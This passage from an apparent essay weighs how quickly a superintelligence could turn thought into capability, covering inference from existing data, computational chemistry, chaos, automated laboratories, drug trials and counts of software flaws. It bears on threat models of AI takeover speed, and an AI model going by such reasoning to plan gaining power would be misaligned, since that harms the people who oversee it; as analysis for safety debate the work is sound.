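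A count of missed ideas also doesn't show how much power they would give to whoever found them. Nuclear fission, which physicists also noticed late, matters more than a thousand improvements to luggage. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that year that the uranium nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up, and chemists in Berlin didn't find the pieces until the end of 1938. A superintelligence could probably have saved those four years. It would have had more trouble shortening the next six and a half years, when the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, by Grace's estimate, much of it on factories to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs.

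## What can be worked out without new experiments

Ida Noddack could suggest fission without running an experiment because Fermi's team had already published the results of one. A superintelligence would start with far more, since it could read every published measurement and use laws of physics that people have tested for centuries. How many new experiments it would still need depends on how much anyone can infer from existing data and calculate from existing laws.

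### The third frame of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky makes a bold claim about how much can be inferred from little data, using a story set on an Earth where the average person would have an IQ of 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, and people realize that each change carries one bit of a message. The message stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, and a second one arrives ten years later. Physicists work out that the messages are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. From only the first eighth of the second picture, one group finds equations of motion that predict the rest well. People eventually learn that they live in a computer simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent, and for whom those ten years last about five thousandths of a second.

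Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that matter curves space and time, though it might not be the reasoner's favourite hypothesis.

The argument behind this rests on counting bits of evidence. Suppose a billion hypotheses are equally likely. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out no more than half of them. (A surprising answer can rule out more, but such answers are rare.) So n answers can shorten the list by a factor of at most 2^n on average. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, 30 bits can single out one hypothesis in a billion. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, while a compact statement of the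 known laws of physics might take a few thousand. If every bit were useful, three frames would therefore hold more than enough information to identify those laws.

Most of the bits aren't useful, and the story includes the caveat that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal bases a detailed objection on this. Under Newton's law of gravitation, all masses attract one another, but a film of two falling apples shows both falling at the same rate and neither moving towards the other. That looks like evidence against the law to anyone who doesn't know that there is a planet out of shot. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, and each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller,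 but no webcam could detect either distance.)

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in the 1790s. He needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance, and a case to keep out draughts. Such a setup doesn't occur by accident, so a video of ordinary life is unlikely to contain the experiment's result.

The frames also fit many simpler explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. titotal invited readers to work out relativity from one picture of an apple and one of some grass. titotal later revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

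The best reply to this argument is that Yudkowsky made a weaker claim than the one it refutes. He said the reasoner would consider general relativity, and titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. Yudkowsky's standard of ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for learning that would require infinite computing power. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data, and gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2^−L. General relativity is among the theories considered, but so is everything else that a computer can calculate. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than the rule that things fall with constant acceleration, it starts out about 10^30 times less likely. If both predict the same pixels, more frames will not change those odds.

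A defender could answer that general relativity doesn't take much longer to state than Newton's theory for a mind familiar with curved geometry. A physicist who already knows that nothing travels faster than light also has good reason to prefer general relativity, because gravity acts instantly in Newton's theory. But physicists learned about that limit from other experiments, and a reasoner couldn't learn it from three frames of an apple. So the claim is true only in the sense that the reasoner's list of possible theories would include general relativity, which wouldn't help it build anything.

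titotal accepts that no real AI would have so little to go on. Yudkowsky's broader point, that people get much less out of their data than they could, therefore survives the objection. Einstein's own work is a better test of it.

### What Einstein already had

Mercury's oval orbit around the Sun slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but Newton's theory leaves 43 arcseconds a century unexplained. At that rate, one full turn would take three million years. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier discovered the discrepancy in 1859, using a century and a half of timed observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun.

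Einstein wanted to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as early as 1907, when he wrote a letter about it that is cited in *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004) describes a notebook in which he considered the equations of general relativity about three years before he published them. He rejected them because he thought their physical consequences were wrong, and in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a different theory. That June he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what the new theory implied for Mercury. It explained only 18 of the anomaly's 43 arcseconds per century, but he kept it for two more years.

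In September 1915 Einstein found that his theory of gravity couldn't treat rotation as he wanted, and in October he found that his argument for its uniqueness was wrong. In November he submitted four papers in four weeks. The first brought back equations from his notebook, the third explained the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the final equations.

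Einstein didn't need a new measurement to go back to the equations he had rejected. A better thinker with the same data could probably have saved most of those three years, which supports Yudkowsky. But *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) calls Einstein's later claim that he had simply chosen the most natural mathematics highly misleading. His equations also had to conserve energy and agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. Both requirements sum up a huge number of earlier experiments, so he worked from much more than one odd fact about Mercury.

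When someone asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, he said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence in *Einstein's Arrogance*. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that only one wrong theory in a million would pass provides 20 bits and leaves about a hundred candidates. Einstein must therefore have had enough evidence to single out the right equations before he could write them down. Having exactly enough and no more would be a strange coincidence, so he probably had good reason to be sure.

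The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists think they are right but are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Luck can replace some of the evidence. If a thousand physicists each follow a different hunch, one of them may happen to pick the right one, which saves him about ten bits of evidence, and he is the one we remember. But it's hard to believe that luck supplied all 27 bits.

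We can roughly estimate how much evidence Mercury provided. Suppose a wrong theory was equally likely to give any figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and astronomers could tell apart figures one arcsecond apart. Then only one wrong theory in a hundred would match the observations, so a match provides just under 7 bits of evidence. Einstein had tried at least two theories on Mercury, which doubles the chance of an accidental match and reduces the evidence by one bit. The rest of his evidence must have come from the other requirements.

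Earman and Glymour (1980) report that British physicists knew before 1919 that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit, but still weren't disposed to accept the theory. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls the rule that only new observations count a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. The rule has a purpose, since a theorist can often adjust a theory to fit a known number. But general relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to get Mercury's 43 arcseconds per century, so the result deserved more weight than British physicists gave it. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky adds that scientists must judge ideas on existing data anyway, to decide which ones to test.

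### The eclipse

The 1919 eclipse tested a prediction that Einstein had initially got wrong. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity would shift the apparent position of a star beside it by 0.87 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.75, because the Sun also curves the space the light crosses. Several earlier attempts to measure the shift failed because of bad weather and the First World War. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, remarks that this was perhaps fortunate, since an early success would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an eight-year wait, but they count from the wrong prediction, and the eclipse came only three and a half years after the final equations.

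On 29 May 1919 British teams photographed the stars around the Sun from Brazil and from Príncipe, an island off West Africa. A small lens in Brazil gave a shift of 1.98 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.18. If the only errors were random and followed a bell curve, this measurement would favour a shift of 1.75 arcseconds over one of 0.87 by about 80 million to one, or 26 bits.

However, the main instrument at the same site gave 0.93. It had gone out of focus during the eclipse, so Frank Dyson, the head of the Royal Greenwich Observatory, relied on the small lens instead. Kennefick thinks he was right, partly because astronomers who remeasured the plates in 1979 got 1.55 from the main instrument. But the possibility of such a fault means that 26 bits is much too high. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that a lens has a fault that could produce either answer, its reading can't provide much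 more than 4 bits. By this rough estimate, one instrument's photographs of the eclipse might have added less evidence than Mercury had already provided.

Better thinking could therefore have produced general relativity sooner, and justified a good deal of confidence in it before the 1919 eclipse expedition to Brazil. But the unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit had to be measured, and a genius in 1700 would have had to wait for a longer record of the planet's movements or for much better telescopes.

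### From known laws to particular answers

A modern AI can look up relativity rather than rediscover it. Physicists already know the laws that govern nearly everything engineers build. But people in titotal's field, computational physics, have trouble working out what those laws imply. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind chemistry were completely known, but that the equations were too complicated to solve.

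This is because quantum mechanics requires a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. On a coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points around a molecule, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each point, and describing two takes a million. A water molecule has ten electrons and takes 10^30. Electrons are interchangeable, which reduces this by a factor of 10!, or about 3.6 million, but still leaves almost 3 × 10^23. For caffeine, which has 102 electrons, even the reduced count is above 10^140, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

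Chemists get around this with approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces all those arrangements with the density of electrons at each point, so 1,000 numbers are enough for any molecule on this grid. In typical versions, doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The method would be exact if chemists knew the right formula for one part of the energy, but they have only approximate ones. With common ones, the calculated band gap of silicon (the energy that frees an electron to carry current) is about half the measured value. A more accurate method, coupled cluster theory, often gives the energies of small molecules to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, but doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take 128 times as long.

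Small errors in energy matter because the speed of a reaction depends on them exponentially. At room temperature, an error of E kilocalories per mole in the energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of

e^(E/0.593).

At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol makes it wrong by a factor of about 160. A chemist who wants to know which of two reactions will be faster may therefore have to run both. Chemists also need measurements to learn which approximation to trust for each kind of molecule.

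The exponential growth applies to exact calculation on ordinary computers. It doesn't rule out much better approximations for the molecules people care about, and a superintelligence would have good reason to look for them. A large quantum computer might avoid the growth for some problems.

### When small errors grow

Better approximations help much less in a chaotic system, such as the three orbiting bodies in Amodei's essay, because small errors grow fast. On a pinball table, for example, the ball might travel about 10 centimetres between round posts with a radius of 5 centimetres. If it hits a post a small distance ε from the expected point, the angle of the surface differs by ε/5, and the ball's path turns by twice that. Over the next 10 centimetres, this puts the ball a further 2 × 10 × ε/5 = 4ε off course. With the original ε, each bounce multiplies the error by about five, or slightly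 more than two doublings.

Start with an error the size of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, and is 2.4 centimetres. You can no longer say reliably whether the ball will hit the next post. Quantum mechanics sets a lower limit on the error, roughly 10^−17 metres for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, and even from there the forecast fails after about 22 bounces. For any system whose errors double every D seconds, a forecast lasts

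D × log2(largest error you can accept ÷ error at the start).

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some abilities in ways no intelligence can overcome. They assume a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory that still obeys physical law, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, someone who needs a ball to end up in a particular hole can build a chute instead of predicting how the ball will bounce.

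Both points are right, and together they make chaos a weak argument about engineering. Chaos rules out a detailed weather forecast for a day next year, but engineers mostly want machines that work despite small disturbances, and they often need only averages. For example, the pressure of gas in a bottle is easy to calculate, even though nobody can predict where one molecule will be a microsecond from now.

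### Where computation has already replaced experiments

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best-known success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted shapes in a blind contest with a typical error of about one ångström along the protein's backbone, less than the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had measured the shapes of fewer than 200,000 in half a century.

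AlphaFold learned from those measured structures, which biologists had been depositing in a public archive since 1971. It also used protein sequences from many species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so comparing the sequences reveals which parts are close together. Its predictions are worse for proteins with few known relatives. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could have solved the problem from the laws of physics alone.

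The archive already exists, so any future AI can use it. In the scenario Kelly attacked, an AI solved protein folding within hours, which now looks much less far-fetched. The rest of the scenario required proteins that build a machine. Designing them depends partly on how the proteins move and what else they stick to, which their shapes don't fully reveal. Protein designers still make a batch of candidates and test which ones work, though automated laboratories may shorten that step.

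Machine-learned chemistry relies less directly on the laboratory. In 2025 Microsoft Research released Skala, which uses a neural network to supply the formula that density functional theory lacks. Skala runs about as fast as methods that need little computation, but its average error for the energy that holds small molecules together is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, close to that of methods that need much more. Its main training data came from very accurate calculations instead of measurements, and those calculations used equations that physicists had confirmed decades earlier.

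This approach works only where there is enough computing power to produce accurate examples. Meta and its partners released a much larger collection in 2025, with over 100 million calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. They used density functional theory because that many coupled cluster calculations on molecules of this size would have taken far too much computing time. A model trained on this collection can reproduce the theory's results very quickly, but it will also reproduce its errors. Many important molecules have far more than 350 atoms, and a battery or a living cell contains vast numbers of molecules.

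Yudkowsky and Soares's example of robots that learn in simulation shows how little measurement may be enough. In 2019 engineers at ETH Zurich taught a four-legged robot to walk and run in a simulator. They could calculate how its rigid parts would move, but its motors were too complicated to model from theory. So they recorded the real motors for less than four minutes, trained a small neural network to imitate them, and added the network to the simulator. The simulated robot then practised for hours on a desktop computer, and the skills it learned worked on the real machine.

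OpenAI took another approach that year with a robot hand that turned a Rubik's Cube. In simulation, its engineers randomly varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other details, so the hand learned to cope with a wide range of conditions. This is like preparing a satellite to work under either theory of time. The hand needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice and still solved only a fifth of the hardest scrambles. The method also works only if real conditions fall within the range the engineers thought to include.

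### Which unknowns need a measurement

Thought alone can answer a question if the answer follows from known laws by a feasible calculation, or if existing records would look different depending on the answer, as they did for Mercury. In Swanson's fish oil case, reading gave a good reason to run a trial, but the trial was still needed.

Some questions fall between these and the ones that need an experiment. A calculation could settle them in principle, but nobody can yet do it. How a large protein will behave inside a cell is one example, and molecular nanotechnology raises many others. More intelligence helps most here, because a new approximation can suddenly make thousands of experiments unnecessary, as AlphaFold did. We don't know how many such approximations remain to be found. Kelly may well be right that the published papers don't contain enough facts to explain ageing, but he would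 have said much the same about protein shapes if he had considered only how long it takes to simulate a protein folding.

Other facts cannot be worked out by any amount of thought. No law of physics determines which impurities are in a particular batch of steel, or which mutation a new virus carries, so somebody has to examine the steel or the virus to find out.

Needing new data doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. If a design depends on 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, it requires at least 100 bits of information. A DNA sequencing machine can produce billions of bits in a day, while a 15-year test of whether a coating will fail may produce only one.

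## How far experiments can be sped up

Most engineering projects need neither a DNA sequencer's billions of readings nor a 15-year wait for one answer. They go through a series of tests, and the time this takes depends on how many tests run at once, as well as on the number of successive rounds and the length of each. A project that needs N tests and can run k at a time takes at least N/k rounds. If each round lasts t, the whole project takes at least

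(N/k) × t.

It takes longer if some of the tests are serial, because the engineers then can't fill every round.

Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments of two weeks each, or 40 weeks in total. If better planning removed two thirds of the rounds, about seven would remain and the project would take 14 weeks. If robots instead cut each round to two days, all 20 rounds would take 40 days. With both improvements, the project would take 14 days, one twentieth of the original 40 weeks.

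| | Intelligence | Money | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Rules out bad designs in advance and picks more informative tests | Helps only by paying for more tests per round | Helps only by running more tests per round |
| Time per round | May find a quicker test or an earlier sign of the result | Buys priority, spare parts and night shifts | Removes handling and queues, but can't hurry the process under study |
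| Tests at once | Untangles results from many tests run together | Buys more copies of the equipment | Makes each extra test cheaper |

A round can be cut to two days only if most of the original two weeks was spent waiting for supplies, technicians and analysis. If the sample needs ten days to react, the 20 rounds will take at least 200 days, unless somebody finds a faster test.

### How software chooses the next test

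A self-driving laboratory combines robots that carry out experiments with software that reads the results and picks the next ones. The most common method for picking them is Bayesian optimization. Suppose a chemist wants the oven temperature that produces the strongest ceramic. After a few tests, the software estimates the strength at every untested temperature and how uncertain each estimate is. One common rule is to test the temperature with the highest value of

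estimate + κ × uncertainty,

where a larger κ makes the search more adventurous. With κ = 1, a temperature with an estimate of 75 and an uncertainty of 10 scores 85, so it beats one with an estimate of 80 and an uncertainty of 2. The software then updates its estimates with the new result and applies the rule again.

Standard Bayesian optimisation uses only the final measurement from each experiment. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes an extension that also uses measurements from earlier stages. A laboratory could then drop a ceramic that looked poor after firing instead of spending a week on its strength test.

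*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published comparisons between such software and other methods, usually picking settings at random. At the median, the software needed a sixth as many tests, and the reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Picking at random takes 69 tests to give an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of settings, so a sixfold reduction would bring this down to about 12.

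Running 12 tests chosen by software can still take longer than running 69 random ones. Random tests don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough equipment can run all 69 in one round, while software that waits for each result needs 12 rounds. Laboratories often compromise by letting the software choose a batch at a time. The sixfold figure therefore measures a saving in materials and machine time, and is a poor guide to how much sooner the answer arrives.

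Random picking is also a weak baseline. In a simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 tests and the software needed 10. In a harder comparison, the software and 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists did better over the first five tests, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the fifteenth test the software had overtaken them on average, and within 50 tests it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

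One experiment in Adesiji and colleagues' collection bears directly on whether thought can replace physical tests. Researchers looking for a tough mechanical structure gave one version of the software the results of a computer simulation before it started. That version needed a tenth as many physical tests as one that started without them. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, but engineers can already simulate the strength of a structure fairly well, and nobody has an equally good simulation of a living cell.

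### The A-Lab dispute

Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can check them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published by Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in November 2023, described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. Software proposed the recipes, interpreted the X-ray patterns and tried new recipes when the first ones failed. The paper reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, most of them with recipes the software had based on older publications.

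The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data with colleagues and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's interpretations fitted the data badly. A more general problem was that the predictions gave each kind of metal atom its own fixed place, whereas in many real materials different metals share places at random. The critics thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but maintained that the work had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do.

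The robots did mix and heat powders for 17 days with little help, so the dispute mostly doesn't affect the claim about how fast the robots handle materials. But a round of experiments isn't finished until somebody knows the result. If experts must spend weeks analyzing patterns that a machine produced in hours, the analysis becomes the bottleneck. A superintelligence would presumably be better at the analysis, and this bottleneck looks easier to remove than a chemical reaction that takes ten days.

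### Language models in charge of the robots

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a system in which the language model GPT-5 chose experiments for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells. After six rounds, the best mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best previously published one. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that 29,527 different mixtures were tested, whereas OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000.

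The six rounds took six months, although each reaction ran for only about 20 hours. If all the mixtures in a round had run together, the reactions would have taken about five days in total. The remaining time presumably went on preparation, queues for the machines, analysis and changes to the system. The reaction times would therefore have allowed the same six rounds to finish much sooner.

It's harder to tell how much GPT-5's intelligence contributed. Staff improved the materials between rounds, and before the fourth round they also gave the model internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but with so many changes at once, it's unclear which were responsible. The study also didn't compare GPT-5 with a human team or a standard optimization program using the same robots. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform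 Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's head, Jason Kelly, attributes the gain to testing around the clock and sharing data across many parallel hypotheses, rather than to the model being smarter than scientists. He sells laboratory automation, so he has an interest in crediting the robots, but nothing in the study contradicts him.

Language models can also use older software to choose which tests to run. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes AI agents that set up and run established Bayesian optimization programs, including on two physical platforms. Its benchmarks support combining agents with these programs, but give only qualified support for splitting the work among specialist agents.

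Better first guesses can save whole rounds of experiments. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026) reports that AI models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, with little human involvement, and more than 20% of the designs worked. If each design for a target has a 20% chance, testing 20 at once gives a 99% chance that at least one will work. At 1% each, a laboratory would need to test about 440 for the same odds. But the success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to 0% for others. Testing more designs of the same kind might never help with the targets where every design failed, and another round would need a new idea.

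### A discovery in 21 hours, or four years

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that seemed to show how much of biology can be sped up. Some 950 AI agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences for unusual relatives of a known type of enzyme and reached a shortlist of 20 in 21 hours. Anthropic says this would have taken an expert weeks or even months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues present this in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* as evidence that language models can notice oddities that standard search programs would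 miss, because those programs look for features chosen in advance.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The New York Times reported his account, and The Irish Times ran the article as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about them to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre calls the two results "essentially the same finding" in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s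 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Whoever is right, the 21 hours and the four years cover different work. By Mestre's account, the Copenhagen group had found the enzymes at the start, so it didn't spend four years looking for the pattern. Anthropic's 21 hours don't include the laboratory work that followed. Nobody at the company yet knows what the system does, and human scientists carry out all of the company's experiments. The agents saved weeks or months on a search through existing data if they worked independently, and less if Mestre's drafts somehow influenced the model.

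### When people do the work by hand

Where there are no robots, an AI has to work through people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI's advice helps. They randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

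These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. There were signs that AI helped. People who had it succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

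The trial used models from mid-2025, well before those of late 2026, and they often gave wrong answers on the most technical task. A better model would make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits Collins's finding that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. The trial measured how well AI could advise beginners working alone, whereas an AI with money could hire experienced technicians.

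### The Human Genome Project

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, as its main example of people removing a bottleneck. According to the supplement, the project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. These figures are about right. The project began in October 1990, was declared complete in April 2003, and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

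Researchers went from covering about 10% of the genome to more than 90% in roughly 15 months, ending in mid-2000. They spent most of the next three years filling gaps and correcting errors, so the supplement is also wrong to say that they mapped most of the genome in the final two years. When they finished, about 8% was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that their machines couldn't piece together. Another group published the rest in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

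The burst was possible because the work was easy to divide. Researchers could cut the DNA into fragments and read them separately. Few readings had to wait for one another, so buying a second machine helped almost as much as buying the first. New machines that loaded samples automatically made each reading cheaper, and competition from a private company, Celera, gave everyone a reason to hurry.

The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, but medicine did not speed up to match. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, despite enormous improvements in sequencing and other tools. Stricter regulation and competition from good older drugs explain some of this decline. The decline also fits Benjamin Jones's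 model, in which a huge improvement in one task achieves little while the other tasks stay slow.

### Why drugs take so long

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people, and each must succeed before the next can start. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, measured how long the phases took and how many drugs passed them between 2011 and 2020. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, counts trial results through the end of 2023 for drugs discovered with AI.

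| Stage | What it is for | Average length | All drugs that passed | AI-discovered drugs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Finding a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II | Seeing whether the drug seems to work, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III | Confirming benefits and harms in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% | Too few to say |
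| Regulator's review | Deciding whether to allow sales | 1.3 years | 91% | Too few to say |

About 8% of all drugs that entered phase I reached the market, and those that did took ten and a half years on average. The AI-discovered drugs did much better in phase I, which suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body tolerates. But many of them were aimed at well-understood targets, which may have made them more likely to succeed from the start. Most drugs fail in phase II, usually because they don't work. The AI-discovered drugs had four successes out of ten in that phase, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it doesn't show that they are more likely to work.

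Individual results since then have been encouraging, though they don't establish a success rate. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a 12-week trial of rentosertib, which it had developed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo, but the trial had only 71 patients. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists had designed using physical simulation and machine learning, had succeeded in phase III.

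Even a much higher success rate wouldn't necessarily make any one drug arrive sooner. If AI raised the phase I success rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, about 13% of drugs entering trials would reach the market, so a company would need to test about 8 drugs for each approval instead of 13. A rich company can test all 13 at once, so the higher rate would save it a lot of money but might not save any time.

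A drug that works better does save time. Many trials have to wait until enough patients have died or relapsed to show a difference between the groups. In a standard design with two equal groups, a trial that should detect a real effect 90% of the time needs about

42 / (ln h)²

such events, where h is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that cuts deaths by a quarter has an h of 0.75 and needs 508 deaths. One that halves them needs 88. If 20 patients in the trial die each month, the first trial takes about 25 months and the second takes under five. So a superintelligence that designed better drugs would also shorten the trials, which is partly why Amodei could imagine in 2024 that all the testing of a really good drug might take about a year.

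The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how much of the decade usually needed to develop a vaccine is due to institutional delay. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, and American regulators authorized it in December. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, the trial phases overlapped, and 30,000 people joined the main trial. Most of the time saved came from shortening delays in recruitment and financing, and from planning each phase before the previous one ended.

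Administrators could not have eliminated all of the nine-month wait between the first injection and authorization. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and then enough of them had to catch the virus, which happened quickly because the disease was spreading fast. Researchers had also already spent years studying related viruses, so designing the vaccine took far longer than two days.

Some delays that look institutional also protect people from unexpected biological reactions. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men a new antibody one after another on the same morning. All six needed intensive care for failing organs. Regulators now expect researchers to give a risky new drug to one person and wait before treating the next. An AI that could reliably predict such reactions would make the wait unnecessary, but regulators would need good evidence of its reliability before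 they dropped the rule.

Trials of drugs that prevent slow diseases are even harder to shorten. If a drug is supposed to stop healthy 50-year-olds from developing dementia, researchers may have to wait 20 years to see whether it does. Measuring an early sign, such as a chemical in the blood, would be faster, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded death, and they had drugs that suppressed them. In a trial reported in 1989, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. Old records may show that an early sign predicted the outcome with existing drugs, but it may not predict the outcome with a drug that works in an entirely new way.

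## Openings in software, mathematics, persuasion and markets

A researcher can run a program on a suspicious input and see within seconds whether it misbehaves. A computer can check a fully written-out proof within hours, and a persuader or a trader usually learns the same day whether an attempt has worked. If easy opportunities are common anywhere, they should be common in these fields, where a superintelligence would need little more than a computer and a network connection.

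### Whether software flaws are few or many

Security researchers have long disagreed about how many undiscovered flaws there are. Fixing nine serious flaws in a program removes most of an attacker's ways in if there were ten, but almost none if there were a thousand. The number of flaws also affects whether governments should keep the ones they find secret for their spies to use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that a government acting in good faith would rarely disclose a flaw if other people were unlikely to find it.

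One way to estimate the total is to see how often two searchers find the same flaw. If they search independently and find a and b flaws, with m in common, the program contains about

a × b / m

flaws. Suppose each finds 100. If 50 are the same, there are about 200 in total, but if only 5 are the same, there are about 2,000. This estimate is too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both searchers will find the easy ones.

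*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 software flaws that their finders had kept secret and built attack tools for. On average, the flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more, and that severe flaws didn't disappear any sooner than minor ones. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws.

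This suggests there are many flaws, or at least many that are hard to find. But Ablon, in her slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, warns that the results apply only to similar collections. She also had to compare a private collection with public reports, so she couldn't tell when a second spy agency had secretly found the same flaw.

### What AI searches found in 2026

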